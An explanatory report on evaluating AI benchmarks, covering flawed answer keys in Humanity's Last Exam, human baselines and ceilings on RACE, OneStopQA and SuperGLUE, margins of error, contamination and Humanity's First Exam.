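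Some of the 1,143 repairs changed only the worked solution, which doesn't affect scores, so the total overstates the number of wrong answers. Model scores can be used to estimate the share of text-only questions whose wording or answer the team changed. On those questions, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 14.4% to 52.5%, a gain of 38.04 points before rounding. Its accuracy on all the text-only questions rose by 9.95 points. If it did equally well on the unchanged questions both times, the changed ones make up 9.95/38.04, or 26%, of the text-only questions. The same calculation gives 26% for four other models, and 24% and 29% for the remaining two.

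Some of those changes fixed only notation, so 26% may overstate the share of invalid questions, but the unsettled questions may include more invalid ones. The team also used models' attempts as evidence when checking and repairing answers, which may have moved some repaired answers toward those that models tend to produce.

The physics questions may be worse. Ansari and colleagues reviewed the 98 of 202 text-only questions that GPT-5.6-Sol had failed. They attributed 86 of the failures to the question or its answer, four to the grading and eight to the model. One question asks for the ratio of 1 − cos θ for two pairs of stars. Neither quantity can be negative, but the answer key gives −√2. The contributor used the right formula but made an arithmetic error in the last line. The correct answer is 2 − √2.

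The 86 flawed questions are 43% of the 202. Flaws in questions that the model got "right" would raise that share, but the reviewers may also have called too many questions flawed. They were physics PhD students who saw the model's answer and an AI-written preliminary review before deciding. Two of them labeled 84 of the questions independently and disagreed on 24, so a third decided those.

| Who checked Humanity's Last Exam | Questions | What counts as a problem | Share |
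|---|---|---|---|
| Its makers, second audit | 200, all subjects | Disagreement that remains after discussion | 15.4% |
| Its makers, later review | Biology, chemistry and health | Several reviewers / one dissenter | 18% / 25% |
| FutureHouse | 321, chemistry and biology | Published research contradicts the answer | About 30% |
| *The Answer Is Not the Argument* | 99, physics | Incorrect or physically impossible answer | 16% |
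| *HLE-Verified* | All text-only questions | Team changed the wording or answer | About 26%, from its scores |
| Ansari and colleagues | 202, physics | Flawed question or answer, among the model's failures | 43% |

The problem is large in every check, with rates at least three times the 5% in the worked example. The rates differ because the teams covered different subjects and set different standards for what counts as a flaw. A reasonable estimate for the whole exam is between 15% and 26%.

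### Current scores and HLE-Diamond

When the exam came out in January 2025, the best score was about 8%. Live Science's *Acing this new AI exam* (2026) reports that the record on February 12, 2026 was 48.4%, by Gemini 3 Deep Think. In November 2026 Anthropic reported 74.2% for Claude Fable 5.2 working with tools. If 26% of the questions are invalid and a careful reader's answers never match their answer keys, answering every valid question correctly would give a score of about 74%, so the model may be near the limit of what the original exam can measure.

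The *Nature* paper announced HLE-Rolling, a version that the makers would keep correcting and extending, for use when models reach the original's "noise ceiling". In 2026 they also released HLE-Diamond, a refined set of 1,000 questions. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 68% on it in independent tests that Artificial Analysis announced in October 2026.

The 68% and the 74.2% are not comparable, because they come from different models, different questions and probably different access to tools. Fewer wrong answer keys should raise scores on a refined set, but dropping the easier questions would lower them. Isolating the effect of the refinement would require testing the same model on both versions under the same conditions.

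### Do experts score 90%?

Many people compare these scores with a human figure of about 90%. Live Science, for example, reports that experts reach this score in their own fields, but gives no source. The *Nature* paper's main results cover eight models and no people. Its claim of a marked gap between models and human experts assumes that specialists can answer the questions, as the question writers obviously could when they wrote them.

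The makers' audit, in which students solved 200 questions, is the closest thing to a measurement. But the makers published only the disagreement that remained after discussion, not how many answers the students got right at first.

Even as a rough guess, 90% is hard to reconcile with the makers' own figures. If 15.4% of the answers still look wrong to qualified people after discussion, an expert who answered every other question correctly would score about 85%, or 82% in biology, chemistry and health. Real experts would also make mistakes. GPQA's validators matched only 65% of the answer keys in their own fields.

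Having two specialists each spend an hour on every one of the 2,500 questions in Humanity's Last Exam would cost about $500,000 at GPQA's rate of almost $100 an hour, as much as the exam's prize fund. Having one specialist in the relevant field answer each question in a random sample of 200 would cost about $20,000 and estimate the experts' average score to within seven percentage points.

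## Comparing a model's accuracy with the human figures

RACE and OneStopQA allow a fuller comparison than Humanity's Last Exam does, because Berzak and colleagues tested crowd workers, students and a model on both tests. The model, RoBERTa, dates from 2019 and is long out of date, but its scores show how each human figure supports a different claim.

| | RACE, middle school | RACE, high school | RACE, all | OneStopQA |
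|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crowd workers | 85.8% | 70.3% | 74.8% | 80.7% |
| RoBERTa | 86.6% | 81.3% | 82.9% | 86.0% |
| 12 students in a laboratory | 90.7% | 82.2% | 84.7% | 95.3% |
| Ceiling, 2020 estimate | 94.7% | 86.4% | 88.8% | 97.9% |
| Ceiling, 2017 estimate | 95.4% | 94.2% | 94.5% | |

RoBERTa scored higher than paid online workers on both tests, by 8.1 points on RACE and 5.3 on OneStopQA. On RACE, it led by 11 points on the high-school questions but by less than one point on the middle-school questions. The workers' scores fell more than the students' did from the middle-school to the high-school questions, so part of the model's lead probably reflects the workers' low effort rather than the model's skill.

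RoBERTa scored 1.8 points below careful students on RACE but 9.3 points below them on OneStopQA. RACE has so many flawed questions that it does a poor job of separating good readers from very good ones.

RoBERTa scored 11.9 points below the ceiling on OneStopQA. On RACE, it scored 5.9 points below the 2020 estimate of the ceiling and 11.6 points below the 2017 estimate. Berzak and colleagues concluded that models had almost no room left for meaningful improvement on RACE but still had room on OneStopQA.

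RoBERTa also trained on far more questions than the people, who got two practice questions. It trained on RACE's 87,866 training questions and then on part of OneStopQA. The OneStopQA training made little difference, since RoBERTa scored 85.6% on that benchmark without it.

Accuracy doesn't show which mistakes a model or person makes. On OneStopQA, RoBERTa chose the option that misreads the key sentence 8.9% of the time, the one based on another part of the paragraph 3.0% of the time, and the one with no support in the text 2.1% of the time. Crowd workers' errors had the same order of frequency, which Berzak and colleagues interpret as a sign of deeper parallels between human and machine reading. This is weak evidence, because the question writers designed the wrong options to be tempting in that order.

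### Margins of error

The 12 students gave about 216 answers to RACE questions. The simple formula for a 95% interval puts their accuracy at 84.7% plus or minus 4.8 points, or 79.9% to 89.5%. That range includes both RoBERTa's 82.9% and the 88.8% ceiling, so we cannot tell from these answers alone whether the students were more accurate than the model or fell short of the ceiling.

Adjusting for the mix of questions the students answered widens the margin to 5.4 points. Half of their answers were to middle-school questions, which make up only 29% of RACE's test set, so the overall figure depends heavily on about 108 high-school answers.

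The simple formula also treats the answers as if 216 different people had given them. Suppose the students' true accuracies typically differ from the group's average by six points. Even without the weighting, the margin is then

1.96 × √(0.13/216 + 0.06²/12) = 5.9 points

where 0.13 is the variance of a single right-or-wrong answer at this level of accuracy. More questions per student would shrink the first term under the root, but only more students would shrink the second.

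The gap between the students and RoBERTa on OneStopQA is much too large to be chance, because the ranges around their scores do not overlap. The students got about 206 of 216 answers right, which gives a range of 91.7% to 97.5% by Wilson's method. RoBERTa scored 86.0%, with a margin of error of about three points because the test has only 486 different questions, each asked about three versions of a paragraph.

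Human scores from small groups can be misleading on newer benchmarks too. SimpleBench, a multiple-choice test of everyday reasoning and trick questions, has a human score of 83.7% from nine participants. Its makers used to add that this beat every model they had tested, including Claude Fable at 81.9%, but they have since crossed out the claim. The data never supported it. If individual accuracies have a standard deviation of ten points, the average of nine people has a margin of error of at least 6.5 points, much larger than the 1.8-point lead.

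### Putting the same questions to people and models

RoBERTa answered all 4,934 questions in RACE's test set, while the students answered a small sample. If the sampled questions were easier than the rest, the students would look better than they are. A paired comparison, which scores the model on only the questions that people answered, removes this problem.

It also gives a narrower margin of error. The invented counts below match the two RACE scores, 84.7% for the students and 82.9% for the model.

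| | Model right | Model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Student right | 172 | 11 |
| Student wrong | 7 | 26 |

Both were right on 172 questions and both were wrong on 26, so these 198 questions cannot show who is better. The students' lead comes from the other 18, and is (11 − 7)/216 = 1.9 points. Its margin is about

1.96 × √(11 + 7)/216 = 3.9 points

If the two scores came from separate samples of 216 questions, the margin would be about 7 points. Pairing narrows the margin most when people and models find the same questions hard. By McNemar's test, a standard check for paired answers, a split as uneven as 11 to 7 could easily come from tossing a coin.

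This calculation still ignores the differences between students. A mixed-effects model handles both sources of variation by giving each person and each question an adjustment of their own. One common version is

log-odds of a right answer = baseline + model effect + person effect + question effect

The log-odds are the logarithm of the ratio of the chance of a right answer to the chance of a wrong one. The model effect, which applies only to the model's answers, is the quantity of interest. The person and question effects are called random because the analysis treats the 12 students and the questions as samples of possible readers and questions, so the conclusion can apply to others of the same kind.

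Berzak and colleagues used this approach to compare the students' scores on RACE and OneStopQA, which differed by more than chance would explain (p < 0.01) after allowing for differences among people and questions. They did not compare the students with RoBERTa this way, but anyone could make such a comparison by running a model on the 432 questions that the students answered. Only one student answered each question, so the crowd workers' answers, three per question, would help estimate how hard each question is.

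Training the same model several times would show how much its score varies by chance. *Megatron-LM* (2019) lists RoBERTa's accuracy on RACE as 83.2%, while Berzak and colleagues measured 82.9%, a difference of about 15 questions.

These methods need a record of who gave each answer, and some analyses also need information about those people. ReliabilityBench, a test of whether models succeed on the questions that people find easy, has success rates from 189 residents of the United States and Britain aged 19 to 78. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* could not use these rates to compare groups of people, because the dataset has no information about individual participants.

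### Correcting for guessing

An accuracy of 50% means less on a four-option test, where blind guessing scores 25%, than it does when people have to write their own answers. Flawed questions also keep a perfect reader below 100%. A rescaled score corrects for both:

rescaled score = (accuracy − chance) / (ceiling − chance)

Accuracy can be rescaled so that random guessing scores 0 and a reader at the human ceiling scores 1. On this scale, RoBERTa scores (82.9 − 25)/(88.8 − 25) = 0.91 on RACE and (86.0 − 25)/(97.9 − 25) = 0.84 on OneStopQA.

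| | RACE | OneStopQA |
|---|---|---|
| Crowd workers | 0.78 | 0.76 |
| RoBERTa | 0.91 | 0.84 |
| 12 students | 0.94 | 0.96 |

RoBERTa's raw score is three points higher on OneStopQA than on RACE, but its rescaled score is lower, because a good reader can score almost 98% on OneStopQA, which is higher than on RACE. The crowd workers' raw scores on the two tests differ by six points, but their rescaled scores are about equal.

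Errors in the estimated ceiling carry over to the rescaled score. With the 2017 ceiling of 94.5%, RoBERTa's rescaled score on RACE falls to 0.83, about the same as on OneStopQA. Even if the 2020 method is right, sampling error could shift its ceiling by two points in either direction, which would put RoBERTa between 0.88 and 0.94.

The formula also assumes that someone who hasn't read the passage scores 25%, but RoBERTa and the Prolific workers both scored higher without it. Berzak and colleagues attribute "22%" of RoBERTa's performance on RACE to patterns in the questions and answers. They seem to mean 22 percentage points, the difference between its 47.1% accuracy without the passages and 25%.

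Comparing scores with and without the passage shows how much it helped.

| | Without the passage | With the passage | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| RACE, crowd workers | 39.3% | 74.8% | 35.5 points |
| RACE, RoBERTa | 47.1% | 82.9% | 35.8 points |
| OneStopQA, crowd workers | 31.9% | 80.7% | 48.8 points |
| OneStopQA, RoBERTa | 37.2% | 86.0% | 48.8 points |

Seeing the passage raised RoBERTa's score and the crowd workers' scores by almost the same amount on each test. RoBERTa therefore led by about as much with the passage as without it, which suggests that it was better than the workers at guessing but not at reading.

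However, a good guesser has less to gain from the passage because it already gets many questions right. If each reader either works out the answer from the passage or guesses as well as it did without one, the share of questions it works out is (score − g)/(1 − g), where g is its score without the passage. This gives 68% for RoBERTa and 58% for the crowd workers on RACE, and 78% and 72% on OneStopQA. By this calculation RoBERTa read better than the workers, though the workers may have been reading carelessly.

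Neither calculation is exact. Berzak and colleagues trained a separate copy of RoBERTa for the test without passages, and that copy may have relied on patterns that the full model mostly ignored. RoBERTa also got 60.8% on RACE and 68.8% on OneStopQA when they gave it the passage and the options but no question. In OneStopQA the paragraph always states or directly implies the correct option, so a reader can often find it by checking which option the text supports. Nobody tested people without the question, so we don't know whether they could do as well as RoBERTa.

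### Scores above the ceiling

Later systems scored higher on RACE than the 2020 ceiling. *Megatron-LM*, an NVIDIA paper on training very large models, reports 89.5% for its largest model and 90.9% for five models combined. Jiang, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Improving Machine Reading Comprehension with Single-choice Decision and Transfer Learning*, report 90.7% for one model and 91.4% for an ensemble. Their system estimated separately how likely each option was to be correct, then picked the likeliest.

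The 91.4% is for RACE as a whole. *Using DeepSpeed and Megatron to Train Megatron-Turing NLG 530B* (2022) mistakenly gives it as the score on the high-school part. *Transfer Learning Enhanced Single-choice Decision for Multi-choice Question Answering* (2024) still reports 91.4% as the best result from this method.

That ensemble is also at the top of Papers With Code 2's *Reading Comprehension on RACE*, a public ranking whose newest entries are from November 2023. The ranking omits the 2024 score for Claude 3 Opus.

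| | Middle school | High school | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Megatron-LM*, one model (2019) | 91.8% | 88.6% | 89.5% |
| *Megatron-LM*, five models (2019) | 93.1% | 90.0% | 90.9% |
| Jiang and colleagues, ensemble (2020) | | | 91.4% |
| Claude 3 Opus (2024) | | 92.9% | |
| Ceiling, 2020 estimate | 94.7% | 86.4% | 88.8% |
| Highest ceiling the 2020 method allows | 96.0% | 88.8% | 90.9% |

The last row gives half credit for every question the judges rejected, which is the most the 2020 method allows. Where *Megatron-LM* reports separate scores for the two levels, only the high-school scores are above the ceiling. The judges rejected 22.5% of the high-school questions, so if Claude 3 Opus answered every valid question correctly, it must also have matched the answer key on 68% of the rejected ones. If it missed any valid questions, it must have matched the key on even more of the rejected ones.

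One explanation is that the ceiling is too low because some of the rejected questions are sound but hard. For the high-school ceiling to reach 92.9%, about half of the rejected questions would have to be sound. That is possible, since the judges were online workers reading long passages. But the students scored only 82.2% on the high-school questions, so a 93% ceiling would mean that careful readers lost 11 points through their own mistakes, compared with fewer than three on OneStopQA.

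Systems may also have learned the habits of the people who wrote the exams, as RoBERTa did. If Jiang and colleagues' ensemble answered every valid question correctly, it would have needed to match the key on only 53% of the rejected ones, not much more than RoBERTa did without reading anything. According to the Megatron-Turing paper, systems trained on RACE were still well ahead in early 2022 of general language models that had seen only a few examples. We would expect this if training taught them the exam writers' habits, but it could also have taught them to read better.

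The third explanation is that some systems had seen the test questions. Jiang and colleagues added 446,095 training examples from reading tests collected from the web, and they report no check for overlap with RACE's test set. RACE's own questions come from public exam websites, so the overlap could be considerable. The Papers With Code 2 entry nevertheless lists the system as using no extra data.

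This web data cannot explain the whole excess, because it raised their single model's score only from 90.0% to 90.7%, and 90.0% was already above the ceiling. Overlap could also come from the underlying model's pretraining text. *Megatron-LM* checked for this by counting how many eight-word sequences in a test also appear in the training text. It found at most 10.8% overlap for one language test and 1.4% for another, and considered both low enough.

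A slightly low ceiling and learned habits are enough to explain the excess of two or three points for the 2019 and 2020 systems. Claude 3 Opus's score is harder to explain this way. Probably the high-school ceiling is several points too low, the model had seen some of the questions, or both.

To test whether a model relies on habits or memory, researchers could score it separately on the questions that the judges accepted and rejected, with and without the passages. If the model did well on the rejected questions even without the passages, it would be relying on one or the other. Rewording the questions and options would then lower its score if it had memorized them. If the model needed the passages to do well, experts could recheck whether the gold answers to the rejected questions are right.

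### Claims of superhuman performance

A claim that a system has beaten people depends on how the people were tested. Tedeschi and colleagues found that the best systems had passed the human score on six of eight popular language benchmarks. The margin was 8.3 points of exact match on SQuAD 1.1 and 4.1 points on SQuAD 2.0, and the human baseline ranked eighth on SuperGLUE.

SuperGLUE has ten tasks, and at least one of the top five systems beat people on six of them.

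| Task | Best of five systems | People | Lead | Hourly pay for the people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiRC (reading several sentences) | 89.6 | 81.8 | 7.8 | Not declared |
| ReCoRD (filling gaps in news stories) | 96.4 | 91.7 | 4.7 | $3.60 |
| BoolQ (yes-or-no questions) | 92.4 | 89.0 | 3.4 | $23.75 |
| CB (whether a speaker believes a statement) | 98.6 | 95.8 | 2.8 | $23.75 |
| RTE (whether one text follows from another) | 96.0 | 93.6 | 2.4 | $17.00 |
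| AX-g (gender bias) | 100.0 | 99.3 | 0.7 | $23.75 |

The systems' two largest leads over people are on the task with undeclared pay and the task with the lowest declared pay. Tedeschi and colleagues suggest that poor wages may explain these results. They find it odd that people had an 18.2% error rate on MultiRC, where each answer is either right or wrong. Six tasks are too few to prove that pay matters, but beating people who earned $3.60 an hour is not enough to call a system superhuman.

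Most of the smaller leads could be chance. The system's 3.4-point lead on BoolQ is well within the human score's six-point margin of error. The human lead on COPA, a test about causes and effects, could also be chance. People scored 100% and the best system scored 99.4%, but the human score comes from only 100 questions, so people's true accuracy could be as low as 96%.

People answered more questions on two other tasks, but still only 300 of the 1,400 that the systems answered on one and 500 of the 3,000 on the other.

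Some gold answers are also wrong. One BoolQ passage explains that shower gel is an acceptable substitute for shampoo. The question is whether it is bad to wash your hair with shower gel, and the gold answer is "true". A person who understands the passage is marked wrong, while a system may match the gold answer by picking up an accidental pattern in the training data. Tedeschi and colleagues consider this a systematic advantage for machines.

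The systems' lead over humans is more convincing on SQuAD 2.0 than on SQuAD 1.1, because the SQuAD 2.0 human score comes from a majority vote. But workers on both datasets were under time pressure. The SQuAD 1.1 team advised them to answer five questions in two minutes, and the SQuAD 2.0 team asked them to spend one minute on each question. These results support the claim that systems match the answer key more often than hurried workers do, but they don't show how the systems compare with people who take their time.

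### Humanity's First Exam

A newer benchmark, from *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), measures whether models get easy questions right every time. It has 544 questions in 136 families, each with one original question (the seed) and three close variants. One seed shows a neon sign and asks for the color of the third letter of each word.

Of the 18 models tested, the five best answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try, but averaged only 85.8% on a stricter measure. On that measure, a model passes a family of four questions only if it answers each one correctly on all four tries, for 16 correct answers in total. GPT-6.2 Astra scored highest on the stricter measure, with 92.4%.

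If a model's mistakes were spread at random, one that is right 97% of the time would pass 61% of families (0.97^16). The top five models passed far more, so their mistakes are concentrated in a few families. Visual perception accounts for 73% of the wrong answers, mostly about positions, directions and paths, or the number of objects in a picture.

Faisal (2026), in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*, reports that four human raters answered each of the exam's seed questions, and that the team kept a seed question only if at least three were right. The raters averaged 90.8% on a single attempt, while the best models scored 96% to 98%.

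The 90.8% is probably too high for people in general, because the raters' answers also decided which questions to keep. If each rater had an 87% chance of being right on every question, this selection would raise their average to about 91%. The comparison is also unfair to the models, since the team kept only seeds that at least one of five earlier models had gotten wrong in four tries. The raters' score covers only the seeds, while the models' scores cover the variants too.

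Nobody has published a human score for the stricter measure, so the models' 85.8% doesn't show that they are less reliable than people. A person who was right 90.8% of the time and made mistakes at random would answer all four questions in a family correctly only 68% of the time, even with one try at each. People's mistakes may be concentrated in a few families, which would raise that figure. A fair test would give people all four variants but ask each question only once, because people would remember their first answer.

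The same human check also removes invalid questions. Selecting questions that models fail tends to favor those with wrong answer keys, as it did in Humanity's Last Exam, but here the rule that at least three of four people must match the key counteracts this. If each person had a 10% chance of giving the same wrong answer as the key, the question would pass only 0.4% of the time. Ambiguous questions are harder to remove. If each person is equally likely to choose either of two readings, at least three of four will choose the key's reading 31% of the time.

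Reviewers also checked that each seed was easy to explain and needed no special knowledge. Faisal describes the human check only for the seeds, so a flaw in a variant might go unnoticed, and one flawed variant is enough to fail a whole family. GPT-6.2 Astra failed about 10 of the 136 families, so a few flawed variants could account for much of its shortfall from a perfect score. However, the five best models scored 100% on a looser measure that gives credit for solving a family within four tries, which counts against this explanation. If this measure requires a right answer to each of the four questions, those models matched every answer key at least once.

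Rojas (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*, describes how the team calculated its intervals using the bootstrap, a method that suits almost any benchmark. A computer draws 136 families at random from the exam, allowing repeats, and recalculates the model's score on that set. It does this 10,000 times, and the interval is the range that contains the middle 95% of the results. The computer draws whole families because questions in the same family are alike. For GPT-6.2 Astra's 92.4%, the simple formula with 136 families gives a margin of about 4.5 points either way. Drawing whole articles in the same way would suit RACE, where several questions share a passage.

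### What to report beside a model's score

Readers can judge a comparison between a model and people from seven facts. The right-hand column lists them for the 2020 test on RACE.

| What to report | Example: RACE, 2020 |
|---|---|
| Who answered | 972 Prolific workers who had passed two practice questions, and 12 students |
| Under what conditions | Passage in view; the workers earned a bonus for each right answer |
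| How many answers per question | Three from workers, one from a student |
| Scoring rule | Average of individual answers, weighted by school level |
| Invalid-question rate and the rule behind it | 18.3%, when all three judges denied that there was a single right answer |
| Scores with and without the invalid questions | Only the scores on all questions: workers 74.8%, students 84.7%, RoBERTa 82.9% |
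| Interval | None published; at least five points either way for the students |
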